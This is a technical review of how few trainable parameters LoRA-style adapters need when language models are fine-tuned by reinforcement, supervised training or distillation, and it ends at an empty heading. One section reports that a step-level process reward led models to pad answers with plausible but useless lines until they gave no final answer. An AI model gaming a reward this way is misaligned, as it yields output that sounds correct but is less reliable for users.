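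The one-bit argument limits how much a model can learn from the rewards. An adapter that holds 90,000 bits could store anything learned from them, and at 2 bits per parameter it would need 45,000 parameters. The argument is therefore compatible with small adapters, but it gives no reason to expect 13 parameters to be enough. They would be enough only if the useful change to the model can be described in far fewer bits than the list of rewards that led to it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

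The 26 bytes specify the whole change, so anyone with the original model, the TinyLoRA program and its random seed can rebuild the trained model from them. The random matrices contain no information about the task, because the program draws them before training. Choosing the best of seven learning rates could add at most another 2.8 bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's compactness to derive guarantees about accuracy on new problems.

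The true requirement may be well below 208 bits. Many 16-bit values are far too large or too small to be useful as multipliers, and neighbouring values will often produce the same answers. Yet in tests on the 3-billion-weight model, 32-bit parameters surprisingly performed better than 16-bit ones, even for the same total number of bits. This may be because training moves each multiplier in small steps, which rounding to 16 bits can wipe out. The extra precision would then help training find a good setting, even if that setting can be stored in fewer bits.

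Kulkarni and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that very little reward information can be enough. They trained so few parameters that they could replace GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings, fits a statistical model to their scores and uses the model to choose the next setting. For each setting, the search receives only the number of correct answers out of 256, which has 257 possible values and so carries at most about 8 bits.

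Averaged over four model families and adapters of one, two and four parameters, the search overtook GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. Two thousand answers make about eight counts, or roughly 64 bits. The final gains were modest, at 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500 for the search and 1.1 and 1.0 for GRPO. The test also favoured the search because it used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. The search had optimised for greedy decoding, whereas GRPO has to train on random samples.

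When both methods trained and tested on random samples, the search still did better on the Qwen2.5-7B base model. It gained 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points on MATH-500 with one, two and four parameters, while GRPO gained 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9. A lack of capacity cannot explain GRPO's dip at two parameters, because the search found a much better setting for the same adapter. The search lost its advantage at eight parameters and fell behind GRPO at 64 or more, because the number of possible settings grows too quickly for this kind of search.

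### Why rewards might need less room than examples

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning to how easily each separates signal from noise. In reinforcement fine-tuning, updates for text features that correlate with success add up over many samples, while updates for other features cancel out.

For example, suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its answers, and checking raises the pass rate from 70% to 80%. After 100 answers, the total advantage of the answers with checking minus that of the answers without it has an expected value of 5, with random variation of about 4.3, so the benefit is hard to see. After 10,000 answers, the expected difference is 500 and the variation is only 43. For an irrelevant habit, such as starting with "Let's see", the expected difference stays at 0.

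A supervised example has no reward to make this distinction, and an adapter with 13 parameters can make very few independent changes. If a change in phrasing lowers the loss more than a change in reasoning, training will use the parameters for phrasing. This would explain why supervised fine-tuning improves little between 13 and 120 parameters but catches up when the adapter is much larger.

The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the training text also differed: reinforcement fine-tuning trained the model on its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used the solutions in the dataset. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Training the same tiny adapter on correct answers sampled from the model would be a better test. If it reached 91%, the unfamiliar text of the dataset's solutions would be the more likely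 cause of the original gap.

Bayesian optimisation succeeds without using the text of an answer, so its success cannot come from reinforcing some features while others cancel. It finds good settings because its score measures the desired result directly. With up to four parameters, a direct measure of success seems to be enough, regardless of how the training method uses it.

### Model size and model family

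Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. On the six tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct achieved 29% of the full fine-tuning gain with 16 parameters, while the 7B model achieved 66% with 13. This comparison is weaker because it is unclear which 7B model they trained. They predict that models with trillions of weights will need only a handful of parameters for many tasks. Smaller models may have good parameter settings that GRPO doesn't find. Kulkarni and colleagues' search, using only two parameters, beat GRPO by 27 points (with a standard error of 9) for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with greedy decoding.

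The model family seems to matter even more than size. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. That result also has a baseline problem, since the Qwen developers measured 84.5% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 74% and the Llama model of the same size scored 60%.

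*LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, an article in the newsletter The Weekly Kaitchup, called the experiments "interesting but incomplete" and asked whether the effect was specific to Qwen, but concluded that the main point seemed to hold for Llama 3 as well. Later tests by Kulkarni and colleagues were less encouraging. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters.

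Full fine-tuning can improve these families. Zeng and colleagues used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B from 21.2% to 75.0%. They also found that training fails if the problems are too hard for the model, and Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 7- and 8-billion-weight models on the harder levels of MATH. At a pass rate of 10%, 66% of groups of four answers would contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. This can't fully explain the small gains, because Bayesian optimisation doesn't depend on differences within a group and also found little improvement. But it searched only the range of settings that GRPO could have reached, so there may be better settings outside that range.

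Qwen's advantage may come partly from its pretraining. Zeng and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions and reflect on their answers, and attribute this to the large amount of synthetic text in the training data. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen problems similar to those in the tests. In either case, a tiny adapter would have less to add.

The gap between model families also appears with much larger adapters. In *Structure Over Scale*, the best LoRA adapter reached 79.3% on hard DeepMath problems with Qwen3-8B, but only 2.7% with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3% with Apertus-8B. The paper hypothesizes that Qwen3 did better because it was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the other two, and because its weight matrices have more evenly distributed singular values. This remains a hypothesis because the models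 also differ in architecture, tokenizer and data. A simpler possibility is that the two weaker models solved too few of these problems to receive useful rewards.

### Other small adapters and other tasks

Steering vectors are another kind of very small adapter. They are trainable vectors added to a model's activations at each layer, while its weight matrices stay unchanged. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training them alone could match full reinforcement fine-tuning on standard mathematics tests. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, one vector per layer would total about 100,000 parameters, which is far more than 13 but only a twenty-fifth as many as in a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

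Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and caution that their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested a small adapter in image generation. It froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that creates pictures from written descriptions, and trained only steering vectors with a version of GRPO. The vectors improved the model more than other reinforcement fine-tuning had in two existing versions, one trained to write legible text in pictures and the other to match human preferences. A small adapter was therefore enough on two tasks unrelated to mathematics, although steering vectors are still much larger than the smallest TinyLoRA adapters.

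## Does a denser training signal need a larger adapter?

Tiny adapters have done well when each answer gets a single score. If that is because a single score carries little information, training that scores every token should need a larger adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's MATH run had 320,000 answers. If each had 800 tokens and every token supplied one bit, the total would be 256 million bits, compared with 320,000 at one bit per answer. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B holds about 5.2 million bits, so storing all 256 million would take a rank of about 50.

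This prediction assumes that the adapter has to store every bit of information in the signal, which may not hold for token scores any more than it does for outcome rewards.

### Supervised training at different ranks

The best evidence for the prediction comes from supervised fine-tuning, which has a target for every token. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. The lab tried ranks from 1 to 512 as well as full fine-tuning, swept the learning rate for each, and made one pass through the data.

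With full fine-tuning and at high ranks, loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. A capacity limit should produce this pattern. A poor learning rate is an unlikely cause, because each curve shows the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by that step. The lab could not yet accurately predict from the amount of data when an adapter's loss would start to fall more slowly.

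Large batches can also make adapters fall behind full fine-tuning, which can look like a lack of capacity. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap grew with batch size, and raising the rank did not help.

Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, trained adapters on a clinical note-writing task. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so the data contained about 30 million bits at one bit per token. On a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 would hold about 21 million bits and rank 8 about 42 million, so the data would fit in rank 8 but not in rank 4, consistent with the result. This match would not hold for a model of another size or a different loss per token.

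In an earlier study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found larger gaps between adapters and full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 as well as full fine-tuning. One set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. The best adapter, at rank 256, ended with 22.4% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Full fine-tuning ended at 26.3%, and had nearly reached the adapter's final score after 4 billion tokens. At one bit per token, the 20 billion tokens contain up to 20 billion bits, but a rank-256 adapter on this model could hold only about 1.3 billion.

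The bit count predicts the results less well on a smaller dataset from the same study, which has 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. A rank-64 adapter could hold about 320 million bits, over four times the dataset's total. Yet after four passes it scored 41.7%, against 49.8% at rank 256, and higher ranks scored higher from the first pass. Something other than capacity probably held the lower ranks back. Biderman and colleagues kept the adapter's scale at 2 for every rank. At a constant scale, the analysis by Chen and colleagues implies that the best learning rate at rank 64 is twice that at rank 256. If all ranks were trained at the same rate, the lower ones may have learned too slowly.

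### On-policy distillation

Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning differ in where the text comes from as well as in how dense the signal is. On-policy distillation separates the two. The student model writes its own answer, as in reinforcement fine-tuning, and a stronger teacher model then computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, the advantage of the token yₜ is

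Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 5%. In base 2, the advantage is log₂(0.05/0.40) = −3, so training makes the token less likely. If both models give it 40%, the advantage is 0.

In the lab's example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin a misguided line of reasoning, and the wrong final answer receives almost none because it follows predictably from the text before it.

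To measure the benefit, the lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath by reinforcement learning, using a rank-128 adapter. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, also with a rank-128 adapter. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The lab estimates that distillation takes 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation, since it also works with shorter answers and smaller batches. The estimate excludes the computation used to train the teacher by reinforcement learning.

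This experiment also shows why a denser signal might not need a larger adapter. The teacher is the base model plus an adapter, so a student with a copy of that adapter would match the teacher exactly, however many token scores the student had received. The student learns the same thing in fewer steps, but by the data processing inequality, the token scores cannot carry more information about the reward function than the teacher got from its own rewards, which was at most about one bit per episode.

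Token scores can also repeat much of the same information. In another test, the lab distilled a teacher into a student using a single calculus problem, which the student answered 5,120 times over 20 steps. Even at 500 tokens each, these answers would have received 2.5 million token scores. The student came close to the teacher's score on AIME, so it mostly learned a general way of reasoning that one problem was enough to convey.

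Adapters fell behind when training supplied more information. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on written solutions to 400,000 problems and then applied on-policy distillation. A rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after the supervised stage and by 6% after distillation. If the solutions averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would contain 400 million bits, more than twice the 175 million that the adapter could hold. The lab also used a large batch in the supervised stage, which puts adapters at a disadvantage.

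### Three reward densities with one algorithm

A more direct test changes the density of the reward and keeps the rest of training the same. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH using GRPO with three kinds of reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward scored each line of the working with Math-Shepherd, a separate model that estimates whether a step is on a correct path without seeing the answer key. The distillation reward scored every token, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

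For each reward, Gernitis trained adapters of five ranks and also all the weights, with three random seeds each, which made 54 runs. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the 100 test problems. After training, the scores were as follows, with the spread between seeds:

| What Gernitis trained | Outcome reward | Process reward (peak) | Distillation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0 ± 2.2 | 46.7 ± 3.1 | 42.7 ± 1.9 |
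| Rank 4 | 46.7 ± 7.1 | 50.0 ± 2.4 | 40.7 ± 3.3 |
| Rank 16 | 52.7 ± 1.9 | 45.7 ± 3.4 | 45.0 ± 1.4 |
| Rank 64 | 53.7 ± 3.1 | 48.3 ± 4.0 | 44.0 ± 2.2 |
| Rank 256 | 54.7 ± 4.0 | 51.0 ± 0.8 | 43.0 ± 1.6 |
| All weights | 55.3 ± 2.9 | 48.3 ± 6.0 | 42.0 ± 1.6 |

Rank 1 came within two points of full fine-tuning for every reward, and accuracy did not rise steadily with rank for any of them. Rank 4 with the outcome reward scored well over one standard deviation below full fine-tuning, although Gernitis states that every adapter was within one. A lack of capacity can't explain the low score, since rank 1 did better with a quarter of the parameters.

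### Why the process reward failed

The process scores in the table are peaks, which most runs reached between steps 20 and 40. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to about zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning, so adapter size did not cause the drop.

In these runs, each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of all lines from that point on. A model could therefore raise its total by adding plausible lines, whether or not they brought it closer to an answer. The responses grew until they reached the limit of 1,536 tokens, and the model stopped giving a final answer.

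Gernitis mostly blames the size of the updates. The standard deviation of the advantages peaked at about 9, compared with 1.0 for distillation and 0.64 for the outcome reward. The peak came at step 28 on average, before the answers had become long. Gernitis likens this to a learning rate nine times too high. But the training program capped the size of each gradient, and the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. Both would have reduced the spike's effect on the updates, so the incentive to add lines may have mattered more.

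*Stop Summation* (2025) reports the same incentive. Adding up step scores led a model to write more steps of general "thinking" and fewer that tried to solve the problem. To fix this, the paper uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. Averaging the scores may not prevent the problem. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%, but the model still wrote more and more steps.

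*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar failure in a video-editing agent, which kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, barely above the 0.559 from an outcome reward alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible steps can make a model sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

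### Did the runs ever fill the adapter?

Gernitis concludes that the results falsify the capacity account and that training dynamics determine how large an adapter must be. These conclusions would follow only if some of the adapters had been too small to hold the information they received.

A rank-1 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has 38,912 parameters in each of the model's 28 layers, or 1.09 million in total. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold about 2.2 million bits. Gernitis estimates capacity for a single square matrix as 4rd bits, where r is the rank and d is the width of the model. At rank 1 and a width of 2,048, that gives 8,192 bits. The total for the adapter is much higher because it covers 196 matrices, many of them larger.

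Each run had 100 steps with 16 answers each, or 1,600 episodes:

| Reward | Assumption | Total supplied | Share of rank-1 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 bit per answer | 1,600 bits | 0.07% |
| Process | 50 lines per answer, 1 bit each | 80,000 bits | 4% |
| Distillation | 790 tokens per answer, 1 bit each | 1.3 million bits | 58% |
| Distillation | 1,536 tokens per answer, 1 bit each | 2.5 million bits | 113% |

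The figure of 50 lines is a guess. The untrained model's answers averaged about 790 tokens, and answers approached the 1,536-token limit during distillation.

Only distillation could have come close to filling an adapter, and only at rank 1, because a rank-4 adapter has four times the capacity. The estimate of one bit per token is probably also too high. A token's score is a decimal number that could in principle carry more than one bit, but it gives the student almost no information where the student and teacher agree. If only one token in ten provided a bit, the total would be at most 250,000 bits, or 11% of the rank-1 capacity.

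The capacity account therefore predicts that rank 1 will do about as well as full fine-tuning with all three rewards, and rank 1 did. The results are evidence only against the cruder idea that a denser reward needs a higher rank no matter how short the training is.

The test could also have missed a real difference. With 100 problems, a score of 43% has a standard error of about 5 points, and distillation had improved the model by only about 5.5 points. If an adapter had learned half as much as full fine-tuning, the gap would have been hard to detect, although using the same problems for every run somewhat reduces the noise in the comparisons. Accuracy was also still rising when distillation ended, so the student had probably learned only part of what the teacher could teach. Gernitis acknowledges the noise and suggests training for longer.

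### Other comparisons of rank

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined an outcome reward with token scores from a copy of the model that had the correct answer in its prompt. The two signals pulled in opposite directions at about 40% of tokens. The gradient from the reward could also be thousands of times larger than the one from distillation, which could make training collapse. This imbalance varied greatly between tasks but stayed about the same for adapter ranks from 8 to 64, so a larger adapter would probably not have fixed it.

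In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) paused about 20% of the way through training Qwen3-8B, found the 16 input directions that dominated the change in each weight matrix so far, and confined all further updates to those directions. The restriction didn't harm on-policy distillation, but it made supervised fine-tuning worse. Both methods provide a signal for every token, so density alone can't explain the difference. Randomly discarding three quarters of the token scores also had little effect on the effective rank of the weight changes. The comparison between the two methods isn't quite even, because the distillation run started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and may have had less left to learn.

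One set of results does favour more parameters. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem, see whether it had succeeded, and write a few short notes on what to do differently. The model with the notes in its prompt then served as the teacher for the same model without them. On AIME 2024, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B scored 73.3%, a rank-128 adapter 71.7% and a rank-64 adapter 70.0%. The order was the same on MATH-500, and on both tests for Qwen3-32B. The 3.3-point gap between full fine-tuning and the rank-64 adapter equals one AIME problem out of 30, but the consistent order suggests that more parameters give a small real advantage.

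Capacity may not be the reason. The paper lists 52 million parameters for the rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B, but adapting every attention and MLP matrix would take about 175 million, so some matrices may have had no adapter. The paper also gives a single learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for mathematics. If the adapters used the same rate as full fine-tuning, that rate was probably too low for them.

The paper describes its signal as growing with the length of the answer. But for a mathematics problem, the notes come from what the model already knew and one success-or-failure result, so all the token scores computed from them can contain at most one new bit about the reward function. A critique from someone who knows the solution could contain much more. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses critiques in a similar way, training a model to produce on its first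 attempt what it could otherwise produce only after feedback.

Two studies of distillation into small models suggest that rank matters more when the student has more to learn. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), raising the rank from 32 to 64 or 128 brought no significant gain for Qwen3-1.7B, and most of the improvement from training came from the first 10 documents. In *Budgeted LoRA* (2026), rank 128 did best out of 16, 32, 64 and 128. Its student was a cut-down network of only six layers, so the adapters had to restore much of its basic ability to predict text.

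### An experiment that would fill the adapter

None of these studies measured how much the student had to learn. An experiment could fix that amount in advance with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which contain about 47 bits per person. A teacher would memorise the biographies. The student would then answer questions about the people, and the teacher would supply its probabilities for every possible token at each position. Scoring only the tokens the student chose would not be enough, because it would rarely guess the right birth date.

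At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on Qwen3-1.7B would be full after about 46,000 people and a rank-4 adapter after about 185,000. Adapting only one layer would reduce these numbers to about 1,700 and 6,600, making the experiment much smaller. If capacity sets the limit, the two adapters should perform equally well until the rank-1 adapter is full, and then rank 1 should fall behind. These thresholds are uncertain because the rank-1 adapters that Tan and colleagues tested stored anywhere from 0.7 to 2.5 bits per parameter, but it is safer to predict that rank 4 should last about four times as long.

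A second set of runs would use the same number of questions and tokens, but with only 100 people, whose biographies contain 4,700 bits in total. The signal would be just as dense, but the adapter would have far less to store. Rank 1 should fall behind here too if the required rank depends on density, but should keep up if it depends on the amount to be learned. Each rank would need its own learning-rate sweep, and the runs would have to be long, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times.

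## What does research on intrinsic dimension add?

In 2018, researchers trained networks with very few free parameters to find out how many directions in weight space a network needs to reach a good solution, a number they call the intrinsic dimension. This number depends on where the good solutions lie relative to the starting weights, so it can be low even when the training signal, the subject of the bits argument, is plentiful.

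### Training along random directions

In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) start with a network of D weights, θ₀. They generate a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and set the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

θ₀ and P stay fixed. Training changes only the d numbers in z, which start at zero. If d is 2, for example, the network can reach only the points on one random plane through its starting weights. The researchers repeat the training with larger values of d until the network does well enough.

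Their toy problem has 1,000 weights in ten blocks of 100. A solution is any setting of the weights where the first block sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Substituting θ₀ + Pz for the weights turns these conditions into ten equations in d unknowns. With nine unknowns the equations almost never have a solution, and with ten they almost always do, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. It would still be 10 if each block had 100,000 weights, because the extra weights would only add more ways to satisfy the same ten conditions.

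In this example the solutions fill 990 of the 1,000 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension is the difference, 10, also called the co-dimension. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalises this definition to other solution sets. If the solutions form a curved surface, a random subspace can miss them even when it has enough dimensions, so the experiments only estimate the intrinsic dimension.

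Real networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so Li and colleagues count a setting as a solution if it achieves 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They found a 100% threshold impractical, because tiny changes in accuracy could change the measured dimension a great deal. These are some of their results:

| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
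| The same, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Classifying larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Atari Pong from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The last three are reinforcement-learning tasks. The researchers trained these with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that earn more reward. Four parameters were enough to balance the pole perfectly, but Pong needed eight times as many as the fully connected network needed for digits. Learning from reward therefore doesn't guarantee a low dimension. The Pong network started from random weights, so it had to learn to interpret the screen as well as to move the paddle.

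An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that how much a network has to learn depends on more than the number of labels. They trained a five-layer network on the 50,000 images of the MNIST training set. Each label has ten possible values and so carries at most 3.3 bits, or at most 166,000 bits for the whole set. The network's intrinsic dimension was 750 with the true labels and 190,000 with shuffled labels, which it had to memorise one by one. The upper limit on the information was the same in both cases, but a network that has learned to recognise digits can predict the true labels from the images.

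But intrinsic dimension doesn't convert into bits at a fixed rate. Getting 90% of the shuffled labels right requires storing about 2.5 bits per label, or 127,000 bits in all, which is 0.7 bits per dimension. With only a tenth of the images, the dimension was still 90,000, so each dimension held 0.14 bits.

### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replacing the random θ₀ with the weights of a pretrained model. For RoBERTa-Large, a random matrix with 1,000 columns would have needed 1.42 terabytes, so they used a transform that multiplies by a random matrix without storing it. They also tried a version that gives each layer its own trainable scale, and counted those scales in d.

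They tested the models on two yes-or-no tasks. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP it does this for two questions. For each model and task, they trained in 100 subspaces with between 10 and 10,000 dimensions. With the layer scales, the smallest dimensions that reached 90% of full performance were:

| Model | MRPC (about 3,700 examples) | QQP (about 363,000 examples) |
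|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% rule is less demanding than it sounds. In an example from the paper, full fine-tuning scores 85%, so the threshold is 76.5%. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs mean the same thing, so always answering yes would score about 67%. Reaching the threshold would take only about half of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieves over always answering yes.

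Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily during pretraining and was lower for easier tasks throughout. Each task's labels stayed the same, so the fall must have come from the change in the starting weights. The dimension fell even though the threshold was a percentage of full performance and so rose as the model improved.

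Studies of other networks also found that the starting point matters. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* reports that as the number of random directions passes a threshold, the chance of reaching a given loss jumps from near 0 to near 1. The threshold is lower when the initial loss is lower. Intuitively, a region of good solutions looks larger from nearby, so it takes fewer random directions to hit it. *The Goldilocks Zone* likewise concludes that intrinsic dimension depends on how the network is initialised.

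Larger pretrained models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC. These models differed in their training as well as their size, so size may not be the only cause. When Li and colleagues trained networks from random weights, the dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33 while the number of weights varied by a factor of 24. Larger language models may therefore have lower dimensions because of what they learn in pretraining.

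### Counting the labels in MRPC

These results show that a small adapter can be enough when models learn from supervised labels instead of a scalar reward. But they don't test a signal that carries a lot of information, because a label and a reward give the same information when a question has only two possible answers. If a model answers yes and receives a reward of 0, the correct answer must be no.

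MRPC has about 3,700 training labels, which carry at most 3,700 bits however many times the model goes through them. At 2 bits per parameter, 1,850 parameters could store them all. RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 parameters, which could hold 414 bits at the same rate. The bits argument is right that a small adapter can be enough, but it overestimates the required size by a factor of nine.

For QQP, the same calculation gives 363,000 bits and 181,500 parameters, about 235 times the 774 that RoBERTa-Large needed. QQP has 98 times as many labels as MRPC, but its intrinsic dimension was only 3.7 times as high for RoBERTa-Large and no higher for RoBERTa-Base. Most QQP labels probably confirmed or refined a rule that the model could have learned from far fewer labels.

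The two datasets also differ in difficulty, and random directions may hold fewer than 2 bits each, as they did in the MNIST experiment. At a lower storage rate, the number of label bits would exceed the subspace's capacity by even more.

### When a longer target needs fewer parameters

Longer answers would better test whether a rich signal raises the dimension. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, on GSM8K by supervised fine-tuning. They kept the problems the same but varied the kind of solution the model learned to write. For each kind, they trained LoRA adapters of 30 sizes and found the smallest that reached a shared training accuracy threshold.

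The paper also gives the average log-probability of the solutions under the untrained model. Converted to bits, this is the amount of information in a solution that the model could not already predict:

| Solution that the model learned to write | Average tokens | Bits per solution | Parameters needed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 9 | 66 | 5.2 billion | 15% |
| Brief explanation | 94 | 168 | 3.9 million | 59% |
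| Brief explanation with eight irrelevant steps | 879 | 1,897 | 2.0 billion | 23% |
| Full explanation from Gemma-3 27B | 222 | 234 | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Longer explanation from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 651 | 825 | 2.6 million | 67% |

The explanations from Gemini contain more than twelve times as many bits as the bare answers, but the model needed about 2,000 times fewer parameters to learn from them. Adding irrelevant steps raised the number of parameters needed again. Across all 14 kinds of solution, this number predicted overall test accuracy much better than length did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.31.

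A likely reason is that an explanation divides the problem into steps the model can already do. Without an explanation, the model has to produce the result almost at once, and if it can't, it has to memorise the answer. This counts against the idea that supervised training needs a large adapter simply because its targets contain many bits.

The parameter counts don't measure capacity alone, though. Memorising 7,500 bare answers at 66 bits each would take about 500,000 bits, which 250,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. The experiment required 20,000 times as many. That is more than the whole model has, because at full rank LoRA's two matrices have more entries than the matrix they change. Training lasted only about six passes through the data, and Prasad and colleagues used one learning rate for every adapter size, chosen from runs at full capacity. Some of the smaller adapters may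 have needed a higher rate or more time.

### Evidence from reinforcement fine-tuning

No published study appears to have repeated the original test with random directions through all the weights of a language model during reinforcement fine-tuning. The TinyLoRA experiments come closest, although their directions come partly from the model's own matrices. Morris and colleagues did not calculate a 90% dimension for each model, but one can estimate it from their average scores on six mathematics tests:

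| Model | Full fine-tuning score | 90% threshold | Smallest listed adapter to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.0 | 43.2 | 252 parameters |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 49.7 | 13 parameters |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.5 | 53.6 | 100,352 parameters |

These estimates are fragile. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an adapter with 392 parameters scored 52.8, so a threshold one point lower would have reduced the estimate by a factor of 256. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an adapter with 13 parameters passed the threshold by 0.4 points, while one with 49 missed it by 0.1. That row is also uncertain because it is unclear which 7B model the researchers trained.

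The 90% rule also works poorly for a model that is already good at the task. On GSM8K alone, the untrained 7B model's listed score was 88.2%, and the score after full fine-tuning was 91.7%. The threshold would be 82.5%, which the untrained model already exceeds, so the intrinsic dimension would be zero. The share of full fine-tuning's improvement that a smaller adapter achieves is a more useful measure here.

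*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) provides another upper limit on intrinsic dimension. It reports that reinforcement fine-tuning of a randomly chosen 1% of a model's weights can match training them all. Choosing weights at random before training is a fair way to pick a subspace because the choice uses no information about the solution. But 1% of a model with 7 billion weights is still 70 million weights.

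In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) distilled four reinforcement fine-tuned models into adapters. They trained a rank-32 attention adapter on each base model to match the fine-tuned version's token probabilities, using text from only 100 problems. The adapters reproduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For a 7B model, that is about 20 million parameters or more, so this result too sets only a loose upper limit.

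Other researchers looked for low-dimensional structure in the changes that full training makes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest rank-1 part of the total change to each weight matrix and recovered almost all of the improvement in reasoning. This doesn't measure intrinsic dimension, because the researchers chose the direction after training had found the solution. One dimension is always enough in that case, because a straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights passes through the solution.

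*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, at a single training step, the gradients from the answers in a group lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. This measurement has a similar limitation, because different problems can push the weights in different directions, so a long run could still use many of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026), which studies random search around pretrained weights, also connects its findings to low intrinsic dimension.

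### From few parameters to a guarantee

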